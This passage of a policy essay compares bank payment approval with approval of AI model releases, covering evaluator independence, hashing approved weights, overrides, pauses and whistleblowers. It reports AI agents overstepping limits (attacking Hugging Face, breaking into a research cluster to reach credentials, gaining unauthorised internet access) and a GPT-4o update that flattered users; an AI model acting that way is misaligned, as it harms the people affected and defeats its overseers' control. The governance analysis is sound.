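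The federal arrangement has been less voluntary in practice than on paper. The June order disclaims any licensing requirement, but that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare, a legal publication, called the result a de facto licensing system. In early November, according to The Information, the administration was refusing to release details of how the testing framework works. Without knowing the criteria, outsiders cannot judge how carefully the government reviews the models it has the power to block.

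*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares the two bills that would put this power into law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would come closest to dual approval in payments, because the developer would propose a release and an outside regulator would have to consent. The SAFE AI Act would create examiners similar to Anthropic's resident examiners, but working for the government. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, enough time for about five more major releases at the rate of one every 110 days.

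### The Midas Project's complaint

In September 2026, the Midas Project, a small nonprofit watchdog without special access, found a gap in OpenAI's published assessments and accused the company of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026) reported the complaint and OpenAI's response in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*.

SB 53 lets a company write its own safety rules but requires the company to follow them, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework commits it to assessing each new model for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to giving the model a risk tier from one to three in each category. The reports OpenAI published with the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra did not include these tiers.

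OpenAI said it was confident it complied with the law. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explains how its practices meet specific legal requirements. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not cover loss of control. If so, OpenAI's reply addresses the complaint much better for cyberattacks than for loss of control, the danger its own agents had just demonstrated at Hugging Face.

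OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them, so the missing entries are not enough to establish whether it broke the law. But they show that some of this auditing is easy. An employee with a copy of the framework and a draft of the Astra report could have noticed the gap in an afternoon before the launch, without knowing how to test a model.

### Would the evaluators be independent?

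In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and METR's people are too close to those they assess. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks many METR staff would fail the independence rules that accountants have to follow.

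METR's record partly answers the concern that outside evaluators depend on the companies they review. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size, framing and vague questions. An evaluator that needed Anthropic's approval to keep operating would probably have written a gentler review. METR also has other sources of money, and in August it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months.

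But these disagreements were fairly low-stakes, because METR accepted in November that the risks were low. Nobody yet knows what an evaluator would do if its finding could block a major launch by its host, and perhaps make the evaluator lose access to the next model.

Even bank examiners, who have legal authority, can become too deferential to the banks they supervise. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision, and his 2009 report found this problem among its staff. Supervisors rotate examiners between banks partly for this reason, and METR could do the same with the people it sends to Anthropic and OpenAI.

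Commercial ties can raise the same concerns as friendships. Apollo Research offers its own monitoring product, and Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. Neither fact shows bias, but a developer should still avoid asking the company that sold it a safeguard to judge that safeguard.

### Secrecy, scarce experts and delay

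Developers have good reasons for some secrecy, because details of training methods could help competitors and details of a dangerous ability could help attackers. Giving another organisation access also increases the risk of a leak. METR had two security incidents in 2026, although it believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either.

Bank examinations are also secret, and the law usually bars banks from publishing the results. The public can accept this because supervisors can act on what they find. METR and Transluce rely mainly on publicity, so redactions weaken them much more than secrecy weakens a supervisor. The best remedy is to let someone with power over the release read everything. Transluce's full report will go to a board committee, and at least 200 Anthropic employees receive each unredacted Risk Report and can object if the public version is misleading.

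The shortage of experts is harder to fix. METR now assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, and if its methods miss a kind of danger at one company, they will probably miss it at the other. A few people can still achieve a lot with good access. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. Developers can reserve such experts for testing models and judging arguments, and have ordinary auditors check procedures.

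Outside reviews also take time. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic would fill most of a 110-day release cycle, so a developer that waited until a model was finished would have to delay its release by months or accept a hurried review. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for starting much earlier anyway, because tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack. Evaluators who have followed a model since training need less time once it is finished.

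A developer unwilling to give outside evaluators a veto could let them delay a release instead. If an evaluator objected in writing, the release would wait two weeks while the board read the objection, and then the board would decide. The company would lose some revenue and perhaps a lead over a competitor.

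## Make sure the approved model is the one released

Evaluators, approvers and outside reviewers can all carefully check one version of a model while users receive another. The cause may be an attack, a shortcut before a deadline or a file with a confusing name. Payments have the same weakness, because somebody can change the details after approval and before the money moves.

### One payee and one amount

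When a customer in the EU approves an online payment, the bank's software usually generates a code. The EU's *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, part of a 2018 regulation, requires the bank to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and to make the code specific to both. Under this requirement, which the regulation calls dynamic linking, the code becomes invalid if either changes.

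Suppose the finance manager approves $2 million for an account ending in 4417, and an hour later someone changes the ending to 9052. The code no longer matches the payment, so the bank refuses it. The bank would also refuse if someone raised the amount to $2.2 million. If the system had recorded only the word "approved" beside a reference number, the money would have gone to the new account.

One approval can cover a batch of payments. The European Banking Authority explains that the code must then be specific to the batch's total amount and payees. Banks can choose the technology, and the Official Journal of the European Union (2018) lists digital signatures among the options. The signer uses a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed and whether the contents have changed.

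### How Bangladesh Bank and Bybit lost money

In February 2016, thieves tried to take nearly $1 billion from the account that Bangladesh's central bank held at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. A US Department of Justice criminal complaint attributes the theft to hackers working for North Korea. A year earlier, they had sent the bank's staff emails from an invented job applicant, and at least three of the bank's computers had tried to download the supposed résumé. The hackers eventually reached the terminals connected to SWIFT, the network that banks use to send each other payment instructions.

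The hackers sent the orders as real SWIFT messages from the bank's own system, but nobody at the bank had authorised them. The hackers also used malware to interfere with the confirmations and database records that might have alerted staff.

The New York Fed blocked 30 of the orders and paid five, worth $101 million. According to Dark Reading's *Bangladesh Bank Theft*, the Fed told a member of Congress that it relied on SWIFT's verification and approved transfers once the network had authenticated them. Authentication correctly showed that the orders came from Bangladesh Bank's system, but it did not show that anyone there wanted to send the money.

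Fortune (2016) reported that after the theft, Fed staff had to phone one of two or three Bangladeshi officials and recognise the voice before clearing an order. By August, the Fed wanted to drop the calls because they delayed genuine transfers. AI can now imitate a familiar voice, so recognising one would be poor evidence today, but it still makes sense to confirm an unusual request by a separate route. AI developers also need to plan for stolen credentials. The OpenAI agents that broke into a research cluster in July 2026 reached stored passwords and keys, and a model with an engineer's credentials could send a deployment request that looked genuine.

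Bybit (2025), a cryptocurrency exchange in Dubai, announced on 21 February that it had lost more than $1.5 billion during a routine transfer from one of its offline wallets. The right people had approved the transaction. The wallet needed approval from at least three people, according to the security firm NCC Group. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* explains that attackers had compromised the computer of a developer at the company that supplied the approval software, and altered the web page where Bybit's staff reviewed transactions. The page displayed the routine transfer, but the request the staff signed gave the attackers control of the wallet.

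Dynamic linking would not have been enough here, because the signatures matched the transaction but not what the signers had seen. Three people reading the same false page gave little more protection than one, much like the three people at Citibank who shared a mistaken belief about Flexcube. The signers could have compared the page with the details on a separate hardware device, but they approved the transaction without fully checking those details.

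### A different Llama 4 on the leaderboard

The tested and released versions of a model can differ even without an attacker. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download. The announcement included Maverick's score of 1417 on LMArena, a public website where visitors vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. That score put Maverick in second place.

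The version on LMArena was an experimental one that Meta had optimised for conversation, not the version people could download. Meta disclosed this in a note in its announcement, but LMArena said the company should have made it clearer. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

LMArena measures which answers people prefer, so the episode is not evidence that Meta's safety tests had the same problem. But both versions were called "Llama 4 Maverick" and the score was accurate for only one of them, so a shared name doesn't establish that the tested model is the released one. Outsiders could discover the difference because they could run the released weights. Customers of a hosted model usually can't check which version they are using.

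### What an approval should name

Approving a model by name is a little like approving a payment to "the machine parts supplier" without an account number. The approval should identify the weights by their hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common hashing method, produces a 64-character code for a file of any size, and the chance that two different files share a code by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. Large models occupy many files, so the developer can hash each one, list the results and hash the list. The final hash then covers every file, as a single approval can cover a batch of payments.

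The weights are only part of what users receive. An approval record for an imaginary model, signed on 1 February 2027, might look like this:

| Item | Sample entry | What could happen without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Hash 9f3a…c41e | Engineers ship a version that nobody tested |
| Running software and limits | Version 88, at most 1 million tokens per task | A larger budget brings out abilities that the tests missed |
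| System prompt | Version 12, hash 27bd…e0f6 | A new instruction changes the model's behaviour overnight |
| Safeguards | Biology filter version 4, account monitoring on | Someone turns off the filter after customers complain |
| Tools | Web search, and code execution without internet access | The model gains access to email or bank accounts |
| Users | Up to 5,000 customers with verified identities | A small trial turns into a public launch |
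| Expiry | 1 May 2027 | The company relies on an old judgement indefinitely |
| Early end | The filter stops fewer than 95% of the attacks in a weekly test | Staff see a safeguard failing and wait for someone else to act |
| Signatures | The proposer, the author of the assessment and the approver | Nobody can tell who confirmed what |

In the third week, engineers compress the weights to make the model cheaper to run. Compression rounds the weights, which usually changes the model's behaviour only slightly, but it also changes the file's hash, so the approval no longer applies. The engineers may be right that the change is harmless, and automatic tests might confirm it within a day. If the test results are unchanged, a second reviewer can approve the new file without repeating the whole assessment.

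In the sixth week, the product team connects the model to customers' email. The weights haven't changed, so a system that checked only their hash would allow the connection. But the model can now read private messages and send new ones, which the evaluators never tested. Because the tools no longer match the record, the company needs a full approval.

In the ninth week, someone publishes a prompt that gets past the biology filter. Nobody at the company has changed a file, so all the hashes still match, but the filter now stops only 70% of the attacks in the weekly test. The approval ends early, and the company has to repair the filter or restrict access. A model's approval needs a condition for ending early because the developer relies on it for months, during which the facts behind it can change, whereas a bank uses a payment approval only once.

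### Software that refuses an unapproved model

A developer can set up its servers to block unapproved models, much as a bank's software blocks unapproved payments. Before loading a model, each server would compute the hashes of the weights and the prompt, compare them and the other settings with the signed record, and check the expiry date. If any check failed, the server would not load the model. The software would also require someone other than the approver to request the release, and it would log every attempt, including blocked ones.

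An approver who sees only a 64-character hash can't check what she is approving, just as Bybit's signers couldn't. She needs a separate computer, outside the release team's control, that computes the hash from the file itself. It should compare that hash with the one in the evaluators' log and show her the prompt, the tools and the user group in plain language.

The checking software has to be secure too. An engineer who could add his own key to the list of approvers could approve anything, like the bank administrator who creates a second user for himself. So changing the list or the checking code should require two people. But one person alone should be able to stop a model or return to an earlier version whose approval is still valid, since an unnecessary stop usually does much less damage than a late one.

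AI developers already use parts of this system. Under the controls in Anthropic's 2025 report on ASL-3, a set of stricter safeguards for its more capable models, an employee who needs access to model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic also requires digital signatures on changes to the code that protects its weights, and extra reviewers for some of those changes. OpenAI lists multi-factor authentication, multi-party approval and detailed logging among its controls on unreleased weights.

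These controls mainly protect the weights from theft. A developer with all of them could still ship the wrong version, because both people who authorise access may be honestly mistaken about which file the evaluators tested. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard also excluded attacks by sophisticated insiders, a group it defined to include anyone who could request temporary access to systems that process weights. Those employees are among the best placed to swap one model for another. The company said it was working to reduce exceptions and bypasses to its controls. An approver should see a list of those that affect a release, since a server that skips the check can load any file.

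### Checks after release

Even the correct weights can behave differently once they are in use, and a hash of the weights would not reveal the difference. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three bugs in the systems running its Claude models had made some users' answers worse over the preceding weeks.

A developer can look for such problems by sending the public service the same test questions that evaluators used before launch. This is about as close as a release comes to the reconciliation of bank payments. Suppose the approved model refused 98% of 1,000 harmful requests and the live one refuses 95% of the same requests. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand comparisons, so someone should investigate. The questions should come from ordinary accounts, or the model might detect the test.

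Releasing a model in stages limits the damage while the developer looks for rarer failures. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in one conversation out of 100,000. At 10 million conversations a day, a full launch would cause about 100 such failures on the first day. A trial of 20,000 conversations has only an 18% chance of including one, while a trial of 300,000 has a 95% chance. If the monitoring software catches only half of the failures, the developer needs 600,000 conversations for a 95% chance of detecting one. The length of each stage should therefore depend on the number of conversations rather than days.

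A first stage without incidents is much weaker evidence about deliberate misuse, because the early users are often trusted customers. But choosing them carefully can itself be a safeguard. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, reported in June that the Trump administration wanted GPT-5.6 to be released gradually because of security concerns, with a separate approval for each customer. Approving each customer is unusually close to approving one payee at a time, and would be hard to continue for a product with millions of users.

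Under its governance framework, OpenAI also looks for problems after launch through automated detection, human review and investigations, and it may learn of others from users, regulators or the press. For models under the EU's AI Act, it updates its published risk report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the risks no longer holds. Such grounds could include further training, a riskier use of the model or a serious incident.

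OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. This schedule is weaker than an expiry date, which would end the approval automatically, because the model stays in use if nobody acts after a six-month review.

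### Recalling money, hosted models and published weights

Victims can sometimes recover a payment, depending on how quickly they notice and who has the money. According to a Bangladesh Bank document that Financial Advisor described, officials sent the New York Fed four emails and a fax, but couldn't send stop orders through SWIFT until the system was working again two days later. Insurance Journal (2016) reported that a bank in Sri Lanka cancelled a $20 million payment and returned the money. Another $81 million had already reached accounts in the Philippines, and most of it was still missing when American prosecutors filed their complaint in 2018.

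The money stolen from Bybit moved faster. Five days after the theft, the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) reported that the thieves had converted some of it and spread it across thousands of addresses. Investigators recovered or froze about $40 million, less than 3% of the total, according to Communications of the ACM. Citibank had a much better chance of recovering its mistaken Revlon payment because it knew who had received the money and could sue.

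Withdrawing a hosted model, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026, is easier than recalling a payment because the developer or its cloud partners still hold the weights. The developer can cut off access quickly, but it can't take back the answers users have saved or undo everything an agent has done. It also needs an earlier version with an unexpired approval, so that it can switch customers to it. Otherwise, withdrawing a flawed model would break the products customers have built on it, and managers would have a strong reason to leave it running.

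A developer that publishes weights gives up this control because it cannot take back copies that others have downloaded. Users can also remove safeguards by training the model further. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 report that this might make it difficult or impossible for published weights to pass its tests of resistance to misuse.

If the developer published the model's weights, it could not enforce most of the sample approval record. People could still use the hash to confirm that they had the genuine file, but the developer could not control their prompts, tools or safeguards, or make them stop using the model on 1 May. The approver should therefore assume that some people will use the model without safeguards, with any tools they choose, for as long as they like.

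If someone steals a model's weights, the model leaves the company's control without anybody's approval. Anthropic limits how quickly data can leave the systems that hold its weights, so that a thief would need longer to copy them. If a model occupied 2 terabytes and only 50 gigabytes could leave each day, copying it would take 40 days, giving the company a reasonable chance to notice.

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can host the model for a few months first. If users find a dangerous ability that the evaluators missed, the developer can still decide not to publish the weights.

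## Deal with deadlines, disagreement and overrides

### An urgent order from the chief executive

Criminals can get past dual approval by deceiving the approvers, without stealing a password. In chief-executive fraud, they pose as the head of a company and ask an employee for an urgent, confidential payment. In March 2018, the managing director of the Dutch arm of Pathé, a French cinema chain, received emails that seemed to come from the head of the group in Paris, asking for money for an acquisition in Dubai. She involved her finance director, and the two sent the criminals more than €19 million in several payments. The case became public through a Dutch court judgment on the finance director's dismissal.

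The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counts this fraud as business email compromise, a category that also includes fake messages from suppliers. In 2024 it received 21,442 such complaints, with reported losses of about $2.8 billion, an average of roughly $129,000 per complaint. The total doesn't show how much of the money was lost to fake chief executives.

A second approver gives little protection here because the criminal deceives both people with the same story. The supposed boss outranks them, so questioning the order feels risky. The demand for secrecy keeps them from asking anyone who might recognize the fraud. If the money has to leave that afternoon, they may also skip checks they would usually make.

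Companies respond partly by requiring more senior approval for larger payments. The manufacturer could let its finance manager approve payments of up to $2 million and, for anything larger, also require the treasurer's consent. Senior people may find it easier to question the chief executive, though the two victims at Pathé already ran its Dutch company. An AI developer could require a board committee's consent for any step it cannot undo, such as publishing a model's weights.

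A better defence against an impostor is to call the chief executive back on a number the company already has, because an incoming call can be faked, even on video. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after joining a video call with AI-generated fakes of the finance chief and several colleagues.

Call-backs are much less useful to someone approving a model release, because the order to hurry usually comes from the real chief executive. The approver can call to confirm that he wants to launch on Tuesday, but that doesn't show that the model is safe.

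### Emergency access and claimed exemptions

Banks also plan for real emergencies. If both approvers are ill and a payment has to go out that day, a bank may let a named employee use an emergency login. Using the login alerts other people at once, its extra powers expire within hours, and someone who was not involved reviews every action the next day.

An AI developer needs similar emergency access for repairs. If a biology filter fails at 2 a.m., the engineer on duty should be able to restrict the model, fix the filter or restore an approved version, and explain her decision in the morning. Emergency access should not let her launch a new model, since a review the next day may come too late. A rival's launch should not count as an emergency, because the company can respond a week later.

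People can also avoid a review by claiming that it does not apply. In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that reviewed major deployments. According to Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), Altman told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need the board's clearance. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who denied saying so.

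Hagey's account is second-hand and does not settle whether Altman misled Murati or misunderstood the lawyers. Either way, Murati was right to ask the supposed source directly, as a careful accountant does when told that a supplier's bank details have changed. A developer can make this check routine by accepting an exemption only in writing, from the person with the authority to grant it.

### Exceptions in the companies' rules

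OpenAI's 2025 framework reserves its "fast track" for the rare case in which a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, not for speeding up launches. The same people still make the decision, but the Safety Advisory Group processes the report urgently and its chair works with leadership on an immediate response.

The framework's clause on rivals is more worrying. It allows OpenAI to adjust the safeguards it requires in an area if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may do so only if it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

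These conditions are sensible, but the clause does not add an approver. The CEO or a designee can lower the standard after the usual advice. The advisory group also considers the risk from rivals' models in its ordinary reviews, so the same argument could influence a decision without triggering the duty to tell the public.

Anthropic handles the marginal-risk argument more strictly. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a Risk Report when marginal risk plays a major role in the decision. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on this argument, the report must also compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected the assessment, and set out the benefits of continuing. It must also describe what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

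When Anthropic added this approval to its policy, it also weakened an older promise. The policy no longer commits the company to reducing its own models' risks to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers do.

Competitors can also make Anthropic's requirements stricter. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead in developing a highly capable model, or strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures, it promises to delay development and deployment until it meets a specified standard. Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is the hardest case. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it would use its own judgement at the time.

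| Rule | Level of approval | Safety standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's fast track | Unchanged, but quicker | Unchanged |
| OpenAI's leadership decides without the advisory group | Lower | Unchanged |
| OpenAI's clause on rival releases | Unchanged | Can fall |
| Anthropic's marginal-risk procedure | Higher | Allows an argument based on others' risks |
| Anthropic's promises about competitors | Unchanged | Can rise |

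Arguments from marginal risk are hard to reject because each one may be correct. If ten developers in turn each add 5% to the existing risk, considering this too small to matter, together they raise the risk by 63%. A board can make the same mistake as a chief executive, so it should consider the combined risk of all the exceptions it has approved as well as the latest one.

### When the testers had doubts

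On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, and in early May it published an unusually frank review of its decision to release it.

According to that review, the standard tests looked good, and people in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, so they had no failed score to cite. The company trusted the favourable results and later called this the wrong decision.

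OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even without a perfect measurement and even if user trials went well. It also planned tests for sycophancy, more hands-on checking, an optional early trial for users, and explicit approval of a model's behaviour before each launch. These changes gave testers' impressions some weight against favourable statistics, but included no rule for who would decide when the two conflicted.

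A later dispute at OpenAI involved more dangerous behaviour. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the company's models went rogue. They worried that staff were not monitoring the newest models appropriately during testing. Executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time.

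OpenAI's own account gives their worry some support. In August, the company acknowledged that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. The emails don't prove that better monitoring would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But the objection was specific enough to check, and to reply in writing, an executive would have had to either show that the monitoring was adequate or accept the risk under their own name.

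### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI has also accepted large delays. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI said meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring alone uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

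Astra, the model whose cybersecurity rating was in question, also exposed an unfinished rule. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it rated Astra Critical under the old one. The people who settled Astra's safeguards therefore knew which model would have to meet them, which fixing pass marks in advance should prevent.

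In the next, broader pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. During this pause, the company also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its researchers' security concerns. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes head of safety Saachi Jain as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

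This is nearly the opposite of the GPT-4o decision, since researchers' concerns stopped a model that was better at finishing its work. But OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny at the time. It announced the delay one day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, so the case is weaker evidence of what the company would do under ordinary scrutiny. OpenAI also decided for itself when it had enough safeguards to resume training.

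### A procedure for disagreement

A developer can settle most of the procedure before anyone disagrees. The time limits below are illustrative and would suit a major release.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit | What goes in the record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object | The approver, or any tester with a serious doubt | Before the planned launch | The feared problem and the evidence that would settle it |
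| Reply | The person proposing the release | 2 working days | New evidence, a narrower release or a withdrawal |
| Test the objection | An evaluator who did not write the original assessment | 5 working days | The method, every result and what remains uncertain |
| Escalate | A board committee whose members did not propose the release | 5 working days | The decision and its reasons, including an answer to the objection |
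| Look back | An internal auditor | 90 days after launch | What happened, compared with what each side predicted |

This procedure would not have required the GPT-4o testers to prove that the update was harmful. An evaluator could have written a few hundred conversations in which users expressed anger or described a bad plan, and compared the old and new models' answers. Delaying the update by a week would have done little harm, since OpenAI withdrew it after three days.

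The committee should be able to overrule the approver, because approvers sometimes refuse sound models. Any override should be in writing, name the members who made it, and include the approver's objection. If the committee accepts the risk only because the first users will be trusted customers, the approval record should also state that restriction.

A list of overrides also shows whether the company is ignoring its approvers. If the committee overrules nine refusals in two years and four of those models cause the problems that the approver predicted, it is overruling her too readily. Even if none of the nine caused a problem, the true failure rate could still be as high as 28%, by the earlier calculation for releases without a failure.

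### When the time limit expires

A time limit can do harm if silence counts as consent, because a proposer could send the approver 400 pages on a Friday and wait for time to run out. If silence counts as refusal, an approver can block a launch without giving a reason, which OpenAI's rule against filibusters is meant to stop.

The developer can avoid both problems by passing the case to someone else when the time limit expires, while the model stays at its current stage. If the approver has not answered after ten working days, her deputy or the board committee takes over the decision, and the proposer still cannot launch without approval.

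For a model already in use, the default should instead be to restrict it or restore the last approved version if staff cannot rule out a serious flaw in time. Staff can deploy a repair to a safeguard once it passes automatic tests and review it fully the next day, because waiting would leave users with the broken safeguard.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most serious security alarms has a similar default. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the rule covers both training runs and evaluations. However, it still relies on people to act. If the rule applied to the research model's internet access on 20 September, staff stopped the job about two hours after the limit. Software could pause the job automatically after 30 minutes unless two people recorded a reason to continue.

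### What a delay costs

If a model would bring in $10 million a day, a two-week delay costs the company at most $140 million, and less if customers wait. If releasing the model might cause $200 billion in damage, the delay is worth its cost if it lowers the probability of that damage by at least 0.07 percentage points, or about one in 1,400. If a flaw could do only $50 million of damage, the delay would not be worth its cost even if it were certain to prevent the harm.

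A company that considers only its own losses will tend to launch too early, because it loses all of the $140 million but would probably pay for only a small part of the $200 billion. The board committee should therefore count harm to outsiders in full. It should also count what outsiders lose by waiting, since users may be stuck with an older model that has worse flaws. Pauses can also slow safety research. OpenAI tried to limit this in August by moving safety and alignment work to its new secure systems first.

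Competition makes every delay look riskier. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful companies will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. This is a serious argument against stopping alone for a year, but a much weaker one against a two-week review. Companies can also often shorten the delay by releasing a model to a small group first. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic release some models to selected partners before anyone else.

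An agreement between rivals would further reduce the disadvantage of delay. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with other developers, though agreement could be difficult. One difficulty is that companies disagree about whether they need to pause. Axios reports that Anthropic considered its own safeguards good enough to prevent the behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's in August.

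### Protecting staff who object

Some objections never reach an approver because the person who noticed the problem is afraid to raise it. Both companies let employees report possible violations of their safety rules. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports, promises to protect the people who make them from retaliation, and updates its board every quarter on all reports, including those it could not substantiate. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. The quarterly updates are especially useful because directors may notice that several weak complaints concern the same launch.

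Fried and Sabin reported that in mid-September OpenAI began introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. About two weeks later, the company dismissed three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been a point of contact for an outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures.

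The researchers deny this, and say they do not believe their dealings with outsiders went beyond what their jobs required. Koch (2026) gives their side in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says he was told the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Another, Jasmine Wang, says she opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. Koch campaigns for AI whistleblowers. Neither side has published enough evidence for an outsider to settle the dispute.

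Even if OpenAI was right, other employees may now hesitate to talk to evaluators. A developer can reduce that fear by specifying in advance which outsiders and directors staff may contact and what information they may share. The developer must still be able to dismiss someone who leaks secrets. But if that person has objected to a release or worked with an outside evaluator, the board committee should examine the evidence before the dismissal takes effect. The developer can suspend the person's access to sensitive files in the meantime.
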